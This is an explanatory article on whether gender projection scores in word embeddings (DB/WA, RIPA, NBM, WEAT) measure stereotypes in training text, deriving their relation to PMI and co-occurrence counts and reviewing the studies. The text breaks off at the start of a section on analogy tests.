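# Do gender-pair projection scores in word embeddings measure social stereotypes in the training text?

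## How a gender score is computed, and three explanations of what it shows

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called a vector. A program learns these numbers from a large body of text (a corpus), using only which words occur near each other. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, so "nurse" should be closer to "surgeon" than to "gravel". Engineers have used embeddings in web search, machine translation and software that reads CVs. Social scientists train embeddings on newspapers or old books and treat the distances between words as a record of how that text associates groups of people with jobs, traits and places.

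To compute a gender score, a researcher picks two gendered words, such as "she" and "he", as a base pair. The researcher then calculates whether the vector for a target word, such as "surgeon", lies nearer to "she" or to "he". The result is a single number whose sign indicates male or female and whose size indicates how strongly the word leans that way. Many papers interpret this number as a stereotype that the embedding picked up from its training text, but other researchers doubt that interpretation.

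### How training turns nearby words into vectors

Most of this work uses static embeddings, which give each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. For example, "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The two best-known kinds are word2vec and GloVe.

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), the word2vec training method behind most gender-score studies. The program moves through the corpus one word at a time and looks at the few words on either side. Every vocabulary word has two vectors, one for its role as the word in the centre and one for its role as a neighbour. For each real pair of centre word and neighbour, the program also draws k "noise" words at random from the vocabulary. It then adjusts the vectors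 slightly to raise this quantity:

log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · nₖ)

Here w is the vector of the centre word, c is that of the real neighbour, and n₁ to nₖ are those of the noise words. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The dot between two vectors means their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Training therefore raises the dot product for words that occur together in the text and lowers it for words paired at random. After many passes over these pairs, researchers keep the centre-word vectors as the embedding.

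Several training settings affect the vectors of all words, including "he" and "she", though nobody chose these settings with gender in mind. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 noise words per real pair for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones. They also discard many occurrences of very common words, dropping each one with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the corpus and t is typically about 0.00001. If "he" makes up one word in 200, this rule discards about 96% of its occurrences.

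There is a compact description of what the vectors store. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often chance alone would bring them together:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Suppose "nurse" accounts for one in 1,000 word occurrences and "she" for one in 100. If the two words occurred independently, they would make up one in 100,000 of the pairs the program processes. If they instead make up four in 100,000, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. A PMI of zero means two words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often than that.

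Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that SGNS implicitly factorises a table of PMI values. The table has a row for each word and a column for each neighbouring word, and each cell holds their PMI minus a constant. Factorising it means finding short vectors whose dot products come as close as possible to the numbers in the cells. Each word gets only a few hundred numbers, while the table has tens of thousands of columns, so the match cannot be perfect. The remaining gap is the reconstruction error. GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) fits vectors to the logarithm of how often each pair of words occurs together across the whole corpus, with an extra learned constant for each word.

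*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) gives two reasons why two words can end up close together in an embedding. They may occur near each other in the text, which is first-order association, or near the same other words, which is second-order association. "Toronto" and "Melbourne" are close because both are cities and appear in similar contexts, whether or not they appear together. In the same way, a job title can be close to "she" in the embedding without occurring especially often near "she" in the text.

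### From vectors to a score

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Writing ‖u‖ for the length of a vector u (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. Many researchers first normalise every vector, dividing it by its own length, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

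A projection measures how far a vector reaches along some direction. It is the dot product of the vector with a vector of length 1 that points in that direction. For gender scores, the direction is the difference between the vectors of the base pair, "she" minus "he".

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, introduced this idea under the name of direct bias (DB). For a target word w and a base pair (x, y), with all vectors normalised, the simplest version is

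DB(w) = w · (x − y)

A year later Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the word embedding association test (WEAT), which compares two groups of target words, such as science words and arts words, on their association with two groups of attribute words, such as male and female terms. Its building block is the word association (WA) of a single target word: its mean cosine with one attribute group minus its mean cosine with the other. When each attribute group holds one word, this is

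WA(w) = cos(w, x) − cos(w, y)

DB and WA look different but give the same number for one base pair. Write out the two cosines and take out the common factor:

cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) = (w/‖w‖) · (x/‖x‖ − y/‖y‖)

The right-hand side is DB with the normalisation written out. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) therefore treats the two as one measure, DB/WA. Some papers also divide by the length of the difference between the two normalised vectors. This rescales every word's score by the same factor, so no word changes sign or rank.

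The equivalence no longer holds in general when there are several base pairs. WEAT averages cosines, while Bolukbasi and colleagues took the difference vectors of ten pairs and extracted the direction that accounts for most of their variation (the first principal component). They used several pairs because single pairs are unreliable. For instance, "man" can also be a verb, an exclamation or a word for people in general.

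Ethayarajh and colleagues object to normalising. In an embedding that factorises a co-occurrence table, the length of a vector carries information (it tends to grow with the frequency of the word), and nobody can in general recover the table from vectors that have all been cut to length 1. Their alternative, the relational inner product association (RIPA), leaves the vectors alone and normalises only the direction:

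RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

Made-up two-dimensional vectors show how the two measures work. Let "she" be (3, 4) and "he" be (4, 3), both of length 5, and let "librarian" be (0, 2), of length 2.

- For DB/WA, the cosine of "librarian" with "she" is 8/(2 × 5) = 0.8, and with "he" it is 6/(2 × 5) = 0.6. The score is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. With "she" first in the pair, a positive score means female.
- For RIPA, "she" minus "he" is (−1, 1), of length 1.41. The dot product of "librarian" with (−1, 1) is 2, and 2/1.41 gives a score of +1.41, again female.

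If the vector of "he" is made twice as long, (8, 6), DB/WA stays at +0.2, because cosines don't depend on length. For RIPA, the difference vector becomes (−5, −2), of length 5.39, and its dot product with "librarian" is −4, so the score is −0.74. "Librarian" now scores as male, though all three vectors still point in the same directions as before. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that the choice of whether to normalise can change which gender a word is associated with.

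The neighbourhood bias metric (NBM) takes a different route. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that a word's projection on the gender direction is an indicator of its gender association and does not determine it. "Nurse" may also lie close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and this closeness carries gender information even if "nurse" itself is equally far from "he" and "she". They proposed counting male-scored and female-scored words among a target word's nearest neighbours. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the neighbours come from a list of about 26,000 supposedly gender-neutral words, and

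NBM(w) = (number of female neighbours − number of male neighbours) / 100

for the 100 nearest. A word with 70 female and 30 male neighbours scores +0.40. The labels "female" and "male" for the neighbours come from DB with a chosen base pair, so NBM is not independent of the measure it was meant to improve on.

The three measures use different scales. Zhang and colleagues scored 48,088 common words from an embedding of Google News text with each of ten base pairs, and their results give a sense of what counts as a large score.

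| Measure | What it computes for one base pair | Does vector length matter? | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DB/WA | Cosine with one word of the pair minus cosine with the other | No | 0.053 |
| RIPA | Projection of the unnormalised target vector on the unit-length gender direction | Yes | 0.239 |
| NBM | Balance of female-scored and male-scored words among the 100 nearest neighbours | No | 0.431 |

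A score of 0.2 would be nearly four standard deviations from the average under DB/WA, and less than one under RIPA.

### The original claim

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with a word2vec embedding of Google News articles, which represents each word with 300 numbers. They set aside words that have a gender by definition, such as "businesswoman", and projected the remaining occupation names on the gender direction from "he" to "she". "Homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper", "protege" and "philosopher" were at the male end. They concluded that the geometry of the embedding reflects gender stereotypes in the wider society, which they found notable in a corpus written largely by professional journalists.

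They offered three kinds of evidence. The scores correlated with crowd workers' ratings of which occupations are stereotypically male or female. The embedding also completed analogies in stereotyped ways, such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". Finally, the occupation scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those from a GloVe embedding of web pages. They inferred from this that the pattern was not an artifact of one corpus or of word2vec.

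That inference is weaker than it looks, because SGNS and GloVe both compress a table of co-occurrence statistics into short vectors, and the comparison used the same direction and formula both times. Any distortion common to the two methods, or built into the formula, would appear in both sets of scores and raise the correlation. The agreement does make it unlikely that the whole pattern comes from some quirk of word2vec or of Google News.

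Two papers by Bolukbasi and colleagues differ somewhat on how the stereotype gets from the text into the score. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* that if "mother" and "nurse" frequently occur together, training makes their vectors more similar. Yet the longer paper warns that such counts mislead. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse" because writers tend to leave out what readers would assume anyway, which linguists call reporting bias. "Nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male" in the embedding, which the paper attributes to second-order association. If a gender score summarised only which words appear together, it could be checked against these counts, but a score that reflects second-order association can contradict the most obvious counts and still be right, so it is harder to say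 what in the text would show it to be wrong.

### Rival explanations

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues wrote that it was still an open question whether gender scores reflect social stereotypes in the training data, an artifact of the embedding process, or noise. Ethayarajh and colleagues had asked much the same question a year earlier.

If the scores come from stereotypes in the training text, removing or reversing the gendered passages and retraining should change the scores accordingly.

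An embedding artifact is a pattern that comes from the training procedure rather than from associations in the text. Training could plausibly produce one in three ways. Because compression forces the program to approximate, a word's vector depends partly on words with similar contexts. Discarding common words changes how much each occurrence of "he" and "she" counts. Frequency affects vector length, and "he" and "she" are rarely equally frequent.

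Noise is variation with no systematic cause. SGNS starts from random numbers and draws its noise words at random, and any corpus is a finite sample of what people might have written. Bolukbasi and colleagues list random variation in word counts as one reason the ten gender pairs do not all point in the same direction. For a rare target word, adding or removing a few sentences could change the sign of its score.

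The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, a measurement artifact. The embedding may reflect the text perfectly, while the pattern comes from the formula or the words the researcher chose. For example, RIPA scores "surgeon" as male with the pair (she, he) but as female with (woman, man), although the text and the vectors are the same. From many such comparisons, Zhang and colleagues concluded that a significant part of the "bias" researchers report is an artifact of the measures. They did not claim that embeddings are free of bias.

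Changes to the geometry can have similar effects. Vectors tend to crowd into a few directions, which makes even unrelated words look similar by cosine. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) applied a correction that spreads the vectors evenly in all directions, then ran ten standard WEAT tests, three of them on gender, on seven embedding models. Over 30% of the 70 results changed from statistically significant to not significant, or the reverse. Effect sizes rose in some tests and fell in others, so the uncorrected method does not consistently exaggerate them. The study does not establish that the corrected result is always the true one, but a conclusion that changes with the correction depends on more than the training text.

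All of these explanations can be partly true of the same score. The word "nurse" may really be associated with women in news text, and compression may then strengthen that association. The random starting point may shift the score a little, and the choice of base pair may shift it again. The useful question is therefore how much each of these contributes to each word's score.

### What "stereotype in the training data" can mean

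Even the first explanation is ambiguous, because researchers use "stereotype in the data" to mean at least three different things.

It can mean a pattern of mention, that is, which words occur near words for women and which occur near words for men. Anyone with the corpus can check this by counting, but they have to decide what "near" means and whether to include second-order association.

It can also mean what the text conveys to a reader, which may differ from the pattern of mention or even contradict it. The phrase "male nurse" puts "nurse" next to a male word, but it implies to a reader that nurses are normally women. An article arguing that women are not natural carers rejects the stereotype, but it repeatedly puts "women" near "carers", and co-occurrence counts include only how often the words appear together.

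It can also mean what people in a society believe. Bolukbasi and colleagues define stereotypes this way, as biases that are widely held among a group of people. Inferring belief from text requires the further assumption that the similarity between words in speakers' language can represent those speakers' mental associations, as *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) states in its account of WEAT. This assumption may fail if the writers are not typical of the population, or if they write mostly about what is unusual. The same paper argues that WEAT mixes the attitudes people would openly state with those they hold without stating, so even if the assumption holds, it would be unclear which kind of belief was being measured.

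A gender score could accurately measure what a text mentions but be a poor measure of what people believe. Evidence for one of these meanings is not necessarily evidence for the others, and papers often conflate them.

### Who uses the scores now

Association scores of this kind have spread well beyond computer science. Ono and colleagues list applications to two centuries of books, dozens of languages, Wikipedia, clinical notes, legal opinions, and court proceedings.

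Much of the appeal of gender scores is that they can be computed for periods whose attitudes can no longer be surveyed, such as 1910. For example, Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, trained a separate SGNS embedding for each year from 1900 to 1999 on word sequences from Japanese books and magazines. They scored 85 words for home, 551 for work and 35 for politics by their mean cosine with female terms minus their mean cosine with male terms. Home words stayed strongly female throughout, with no significant trend. Work and politics words became more male up to 1944 and gradually less male from 1946, though they remained male overall.

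Sakai and colleagues define a gender stereotype as a pattern of gendered word association in language, which is the mention sense. However, their hypotheses draw on theories about how slowly cultural norms change, and norms are a matter of belief. They estimate that men wrote between 66% and 92% of the books, depending on the year, and suggest that this may itself reflect the gender order of the time. The scores still describe what a mostly male group of writers published, which may differ from what the rest of the population believed.

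Researchers also apply the same arithmetic to newer embedding models, which can turn a whole passage into one vector. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) ran WEAT on two of them, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. In place of target words, they used 40 synthetic job postings, half in "agentic" language (competitive, decisive) and half in "communal" language (collaborative, supportive). The agentic postings lay closer to male terms in both models, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. WEAT users conventionally call 0.8 large. But the two groups of postings also advertised different jobs, such as "Regional Director" in one and "Patient Care Coordinator" in the other, so the scores may reflect occupation as much as style. Kitahara and Yamaguchi present the result as indirect support for their main experiments, which tested how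 chat models rate male and female candidates, and not as evidence of a cause.

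## Mathematical analysis: what the score says about word counts in the text

If gender scores come from the training text, a researcher should be able to work out from the text alone what a word's score ought to be. For SGNS, algebra goes most of the way. If the vectors have enough entries to fit Levy and Goldberg's table of PMI values exactly, then for any word w and neighbour x

w · x′ = PMI(w, x) − log k

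Here x′ is the neighbour vector of x (usually called the context vector), and k is again the number of noise words per real pair. In the earlier example, "nurse" and "she" had a PMI of log 4, or 1.39. With k = 5, log k is 1.61, so training would push the dot product toward −0.22.

### A gender score from counts alone

An equivalent way to write PMI is

PMI(w, x) = log [ p(w|x) / p(w) ]

where p(w|x) is the share of the words near x that are w. Subtracting the same expression for y makes p(w) cancel:

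PMI(w, x) − PMI(w, y) = log [ p(w|x) / p(w|y) ]

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, use this log ratio as a gender score computed from counts alone, without an embedding. Suppose "he" makes up 2% of word occurrences and "she" 1%, and that "nurse" with "he" accounts for 2 in 100,000 pairs and "nurse" with "she" for 4 in 100,000. Then "nurse" is 0.1% of the words near "he" and 0.4% of the words near "she". The ratio is 4 and the score is log 4, or 1.39, although the raw pair counts differ only by a factor of two.

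The score therefore corrects for how often each gender's words occur, and the correction can be large. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) reports that "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times in the English Wikipedia of April 2021. A word with a log ratio of zero in that corpus appears near "he" more than three times as often as near "she". One could reasonably call that imbalance a bias too, but this score leaves it out.

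The 2021 paper compared eight female words with eight male words in an older copy of Wikipedia, treating each list as a single word. "Nurse" scored 1.32. Unlike a cosine, this score can be interpreted directly, and it means that "nurse" was about 3.7 times as likely to appear near the female words as near the male ones.

The counts also give a margin of error. If the target word occurs *a* times near the female words and *b* times near the male words, and makes up only a small share of the words near either, the standard error of the log ratio is about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). For example, if a word occurs 40 times near female words and 20 times near male words, and the male words are twice as common in the text, the ratio is 4, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 6.8. With counts of 4 and 2, the ratio is still 4, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 22, so the word might not lean female.

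An embedding would give both words a score but wouldn't show the difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues attach no significance test to RIPA because whether an association is spurious depends on how often the words occurred together, which the vectors alone don't record. WEAT users do report p-values, which they get by shuffling words between groups. When Valentini and colleagues shuffled the male and female words behind SGNS scores for occupations, only the two most female occupations had scores significantly different from zero. With the count-based intervals, most occupations did. They attribute this gap to the shuffling test's low power with such short word lists.

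### From counts to RIPA

RIPA is computed from word vectors, but under ideal conditions it equals the same log ratio times a constant. Ethayarajh and colleagues arrived at RIPA through a theorem about removing the gender direction, but deriving its link to word counts takes only a few lines.

RIPA is w · (x − y) divided by ‖x − y‖. The PMI equation doesn't apply to the top of this fraction directly, because it pairs a centre vector with a neighbour vector, and RIPA uses centre vectors only. The derivation gets round this by assuming that every word's neighbour vector is its centre vector multiplied by one positive number λ, so that x′ = λx. If there is also no reconstruction error,

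w · (x − y) = (1/λ) (w · x′ − w · y′) = (1/λ) log [ p(w|x) / p(w|y) ]

The two log k terms cancel, so the number of noise words has no effect.

The same two assumptions give the length of the gender direction. Multiplying out ‖x − y‖² and replacing each dot product with its PMI value gives

λ‖x − y‖² = PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) − 2 PMI(x, y)

PMI(x, x) depends on how often a word occurs near another copy of itself. The proofs are in an earlier paper by the same team, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, which adds a further assumption here: p(x|x) has the same value ρ for every word involved. The right-hand side then becomes α − csPMI(x, y), where α is 2 log ρ and csPMI(x, y), the "co-occurrence shifted PMI", is PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y). Putting top and bottom together,

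RIPA(w) = [ (1/√λ) / √(α − csPMI(x, y)) ] × log [ p(w|x) / p(w|y) ]

The expression in square brackets depends only on the base pair and the model, not on the target word. For a fixed pair, RIPA would therefore have the same sign as the log ratio and rank all words in the same order. If λ is 1 and the vectors for "she" and "he" are 3.2 apart, "nurse" in the made-up example gets a score of 1.39/3.2, or 0.43.

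GloVe gives a similar formula that also contains the learned constants for x and y. If those constants equal the logs of the two words' counts, as some researchers have conjectured, the GloVe version reduces to the SGNS one.

A claim that RIPA is robust to the choice of base pair also rests on this formula. If "king" minus "queen" is nearly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", both pairs give nearly the same log ratio for every target word. This condition is strong, and the "surgeon" example, where two ordinary pairs gave opposite signs, shows that it can fail.

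### How far the assumptions hold

An exact fit requires vectors with at least as many entries as the rank of the PMI table (roughly, the number of independent patterns in it), and no practical embedding meets this condition (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025, *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*). Work on the statistics of embeddings still starts from the exact solution. For example, *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) uses it to trace how sampling error in PMI estimates passes into the vectors.

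Assuming proportional vectors is a harder problem, because it conflicts with an exact fit. *What the Vec?* (Allen, Balažević and Hospedales, 2018) showed that PMI tables typically have negative eigenvalues, so the best least-squares fit cannot use the same vector for a word in both roles. The same reasoning rules out an exact fit with proportional vectors. Intuitively, if x′ = λx for every word, the table value for a pair of words cannot be higher than both words' values with themselves. But "Hong" nearly always appears beside "Kong", and much less often beside another "Hong".

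Ethayarajh and colleagues call their conditions idealised but argue that they can explain a good deal without holding exactly. Their checks on Wikipedia give mixed support. How often a word occurs near itself correlates at 0.83 with how common it is, so a shared ρ is a passable approximation. The distance formula does worse. −csPMI correlates at only 0.50 with the measured squared distance between two words, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Reconstruction errors centre on zero and shrink as a word pair becomes more frequent. The error may therefore be negligible for a common job title that often occurs near "she", but it may matter for a word that occurs near "she" only a dozen times.

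The vectors can't reproduce the whole table. Karkada and colleagues worked out which part they keep in a close approximation of word2vec, where each word has one vector for both roles, so λ is always 1. The vectors keep the strongest patterns in the table and drop the rest. Training adds these patterns one at a time, starting with the strongest. On two billion words of Wikipedia, the strongest patterns corresponded to broad topics, and the embeddings closely resembled word2vec's.

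The table in this theory is also slightly different. If r is the number of times more often two words occur together than chance predicts, PMI is log r. The theory's table holds 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), which is close to log r for weak associations but never exceeds 2. For example, a word that occurs with "she" at twice the chance rate and with "he" at the chance rate has a log ratio of log 2, or 0.69, and so does a word that occurs with "she" at 40 times the chance rate and with "he" at 20 times. In the theory's table, the difference between the "she" and "he" cells is 0.67 for the first word and 0.09 for the second. If word2vec behaves like its approximation, words strongly associated with both genders will get gender scores that understate their log ratios.

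### Why gender forms a direction at all

This analysis would be of little use if "she" minus "he" were unrelated to "woman" minus "man". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why such differences tend to point in similar directions. In their model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not royal. The rate at which two words occur together is the chance rate multiplied by one factor for each attribute. Taking logs turns this product into a sum, so PMI is a sum with one term per attribute.

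In this idealised model, "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. Subtracting PMI(w, queen) from PMI(w, king) cancels the contributions of all other attributes, so the difference depends only on the gender attribute of w. "Man" and "woman" give the same difference. A gender score would therefore contain only information about gender, and every base pair would give the same score. The model's predictions agreed well with co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia, and the parallel structure remained when the researchers added noise to the counts or deleted most of the vocabulary.

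Real base pairs rarely differ in only one attribute. "Gal" and "guy" differ in how common and how dated they are, and "man" has senses that "woman" lacks. Any such difference remains after the subtraction and affects the score. The simplest version of the model also cannot represent a word that leans slightly female, because each attribute has only two values. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, a 2026 paper that builds on Karkada and colleagues, extends this kind of explanation to hidden variables that vary continuously. This extension may suit occupations better, because they lean male or female by degrees.

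### Two flaws in WEAT

Measures based on cosines lose the link to counts even if every assumption above holds. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word unbiased with respect to a pair (x, y) if its table entries for x and y are equal, which for SGNS means a log ratio of zero. RIPA gives such a word a score of zero. The cosine-based score is

(1/‖w‖) × [ (w · x)/‖x‖ − (w · y)/‖y‖ ]

and with equal, non-zero dot products this is zero only if x and y have the same length. Since length depends on frequency, their first proposition follows: WEAT treats an unbiased word as neutral only if x and y are equally common in the corpus.

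An example with made-up vector lengths shows how much this can matter. Suppose a word occurs near "she" and near "he" exactly as often as chance predicts. Both its PMI values are zero, so with k = 5 and λ = 1 both dot products are −1.61. Let the word's vector have length 3, "she" length 2 and "he" length 2.5. The cosines are −0.268 and −0.215, and the score, which is the first minus the second, is about −0.05, on the male side. In the Google News embedding that Zhang and colleagues used, 0.05 is about one standard deviation of DB/WA scores. The number of noise words affects the result here because log k no longer cancels. The error also differs from word to word, so researchers can't remove it by subtracting a constant.

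Ethayarajh and colleagues thought that the problem often goes unnoticed in gender research because paired male and female words are about equally frequent in most corpora. In Wikipedia, this is true of only some pairs. In the 2022 counts, "girl" occurs 142,000 times and "boy" 124,000, but "woman" occurs 237,000 times and "man" 444,000, and the gap between "she" and "he" is even wider. The 2022 paper also found that cosine-based scores depend on word frequency even in a shuffled corpus, so unequal pairs are a practical concern as well as a theoretical one.

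Their second proposition concerns the effect size that WEAT users report. This is the mean score of one group of target words minus the mean score of the other, divided by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores. With one word in each group, the standard deviation is half the distance between the two scores, so the effect size is 2, or −2 if the order is reversed. Scores of 0.30 and 0.10 give an effect size of 2, and so do scores of 0.1001 and 0.1000.

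To show what this allows, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "door" with "curtain" using three pairs of attribute words. "Door" scored as more male than "curtain" with "masculine" and "feminine", but more female with "woman" and "man". Both tests gave an effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0, and the underlying differences in association were 0.021 and 0.071 respectively. With "girlish" and "boyish", the effect size was −2 and the p-value was 0.5, which counts as inconclusive.

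These p-values provide almost no information. The test measures how often a random regrouping of the target words would give a larger difference than the one observed. Two words can be grouped in only two ways, so p is 0 if the observed grouping gives the larger difference and 0.5 otherwise. The change of direction is more serious because it comes from the association scores themselves, not from the effect size. A researcher who chose the attribute words after seeing the results could report either conclusion.

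Published WEAT tests use more words than this, so they avoid the extreme case but still have a milder form of the problem. In *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues proved that with two groups of equal size the effect size always lies between −2 and 2, and that it reaches those limits when the scores within each group don't vary. It therefore measures how consistently the groups differ relative to the spread of scores, and a small difference can produce a large value. In an experiment with job titles in the language model DistilBERT, they found a lower effect size for a selection in which the stereotypically male and female jobs were further apart. The effect size can also be zero when individual words are strongly gendered, for example if each group contains one very female word and one equally male word. The large effect sizes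 that Kitahara and Yamaguchi found for job postings therefore don't show how far apart the postings were.

### Comparing a corpus with its embedding

The formula for RIPA predicts each word's score from counts, so Ethayarajh and colleagues could compare the predicted scores with the actual ones. They trained SGNS on Wikipedia and averaged each word's RIPA over ten gender pairs, then did the same with the values that the counts imply. The 68 stereotyped words came from a list of biased analogies, and the 164 words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", came from a list of appropriate analogies. They drew the 200 neutral words at random from words that occur at least 10,000 times. Negative scores mean female here, and the group rows give the average absolute score.

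| Word or group | Implied by the corpus | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | +0.162 |
| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The average stereotyped word gained 0.197, while the average neutral word lost 0.006, a change well within chance. They concluded that SGNS amplifies the gender association of stereotyped words but doesn't make most words more gendered than they are in the text.

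The change for "nurse" is very large. For a typical pair of family words in Wikipedia, the formula turns a log ratio of 1 into a RIPA of about 0.31. On that conversion, the corpus figure means that "nurse" is about 1.8 times as likely near female words as near male ones. The score in the embedding is what one would expect if it were 28 times as likely. (The ratio of 3.7 from Valentini and colleagues, also for Wikipedia, is higher than 1.8 partly because they pooled their gendered words, so that pronouns dominate, whereas the average over ten pairs gives "gal" and "guy" the same weight as "she" and "he". The choice of words matters even when there is no embedding involved.)

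Most people would call "doctor" a stereotypically male job, but it leans slightly female in both the counts and the embedding, so neither column reliably measures the stereotype. "Architect" leans female in the counts and male in the embedding.

The amount of growth depends on two constants that nobody measured directly. Ethayarajh and colleagues took λ to be 1, and set α to −1 because that value made the formula for distance fit the ten base pairs best. In the derivation α stands for 2 log ρ, so −1 would mean that a word has a 61% chance of appearing near itself. That is far too high for ordinary text, so α is in effect a correction that makes the formula fit the distances. λ matters more. If it were 0.5, with α refitted to the same distances, all the corpus figures would double. The average stereotyped word would then shrink slightly, from about 0.51 in the corpus to 0.45 in the embedding.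 "Nurse" would still grow, from −0.38 to −1.05.

The difference between the groups is more reliable, because a change of scale affects all of them about equally. Scores in the embedding are 1.8 times the corpus figure for stereotyped words and 0.95 times for neutral ones, and rescaling every score by the same factor would not remove that difference. Noise might explain some of it. Random error increases the average size of a score even if it favours neither gender, and it is larger for rarer words. The neutral words all had to be common, so any rare words among the stereotyped ones would have larger errors. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the shifts in "nurse" and "housekeeper", which were both large and in the direction that the stereotype predicts.

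### Is the growth distortion or information?

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the growth to second-order association. "Nurse" may share many neighbours with female words, which draws its vector closer to theirs than direct co-occurrence alone would. The theory of Karkada and colleagues suggests how this happens. An embedding that keeps only the strongest patterns in the table replaces each entry with the value those patterns predict, so the entry for "nurse" and "she" depends partly on how words with similar contexts to "nurse" co-occur with "she".

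Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this effect pernicious in the case of gender bias. But their corpus figures include only first-order association, so any contribution from second-order association will look like amplification by definition. Second-order association is also a property of the text, and anyone can compute it from the same counts without training an embedding.

In *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models* (2025), Apsel and Jones repeated the ten original WEAT tests on 67 million words of web text, once with each of two count-based measures instead of cosines. The first-order measure was PMI with negative values set to zero. The second-order measure took the words most strongly associated with each of two words and added up the associations they had in common. Nine of the ten biases were significant with the first-order measure and five with the second-order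 measure.

Three of the tests were about gender. Male names were more associated with career words and female names with family words in both versions, with effect sizes of 1.67 and 1.40. The tests comparing mathematics and science with the arts gave strong first-order effects (1.20 and 1.33, respectively) but weak, non-significant second-order ones (0.45 and 0.25). The career result came almost entirely from female names. In the first-order counts, they were much closer to family than to career, while male names were equally associated with both.

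So at least one gender stereotype is present in the second-order statistics of ordinary text before any embedding is trained. The weak results for science and mathematics count against the idea that second-order association always strengthens a stereotype, though not decisively. The tests used only eight target words per group, and as Schröder and colleagues showed, a smaller effect size may mean that the words vary more in their associations rather than that the overall association is weaker.

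Indirect association can reveal stereotypes that direct counts miss. Apsel and Jones compared mental illness with physical illness and found no significant difference in direct (first-order) association with words for "temporary", but a very large difference in indirect (second-order) association (effect size 1.71). They suggest that people may express this stereotype indirectly because stating it outright is less acceptable. If writers also express gender stereotypes indirectly, a score based only on direct co-occurrence would understate the stereotypes in the text.

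Korchinski and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers deleted from the corpus every direct pairing of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart, such as "king" with "queen", and found that word analogies still worked. The gender direction must therefore depend largely on how these words relate to the rest of the vocabulary.

But a score can carry real information about the text without measuring a stereotype. "Hormonal", one of the 200 supposedly neutral words, scores −0.326 in the corpus and −0.551 in the embedding, presumably because of what people write about when they use it. "Nurse" may likewise move towards "she" because it shares neighbours with "pregnant" and "midwife", which would reflect the subject matter of the articles more than the writers' views on who should be a nurse. Valentini and colleagues note that second-order association helps with sparse data, since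 a rare word's score can draw on evidence from its synonyms, but a researcher can then no longer tell whether a score comes from passages about women or from a chain of shared topics.

The indirect part of the score also seems to add little to the match with employment figures. In Valentini and colleagues' Wikipedia data, the log ratio correlated at 0.69 with the share of women in US occupations, and the SGNS and GloVe scores both correlated at 0.71. A sharper test would check whether each word's second-order association in the corpus predicts how much its score grows in the embedding. Neither Ethayarajh and colleagues nor Apsel and Jones ran this test, so it remains unknown how much of the jump for "nurse" has a basis in the text.

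## Analogy tests and the "computer programmer" example

Bolukbasi and colleagues offered both gender scores for occupations and analogies as evidence that embeddings contain stereotypes. Their paper takes its title from one of the analogies, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker." Analogies and gender scores use the same vectors and much of the same arithmetic, so critics of one have often thought their objections also apply to the other.

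### How vector arithmetic answers an analogy

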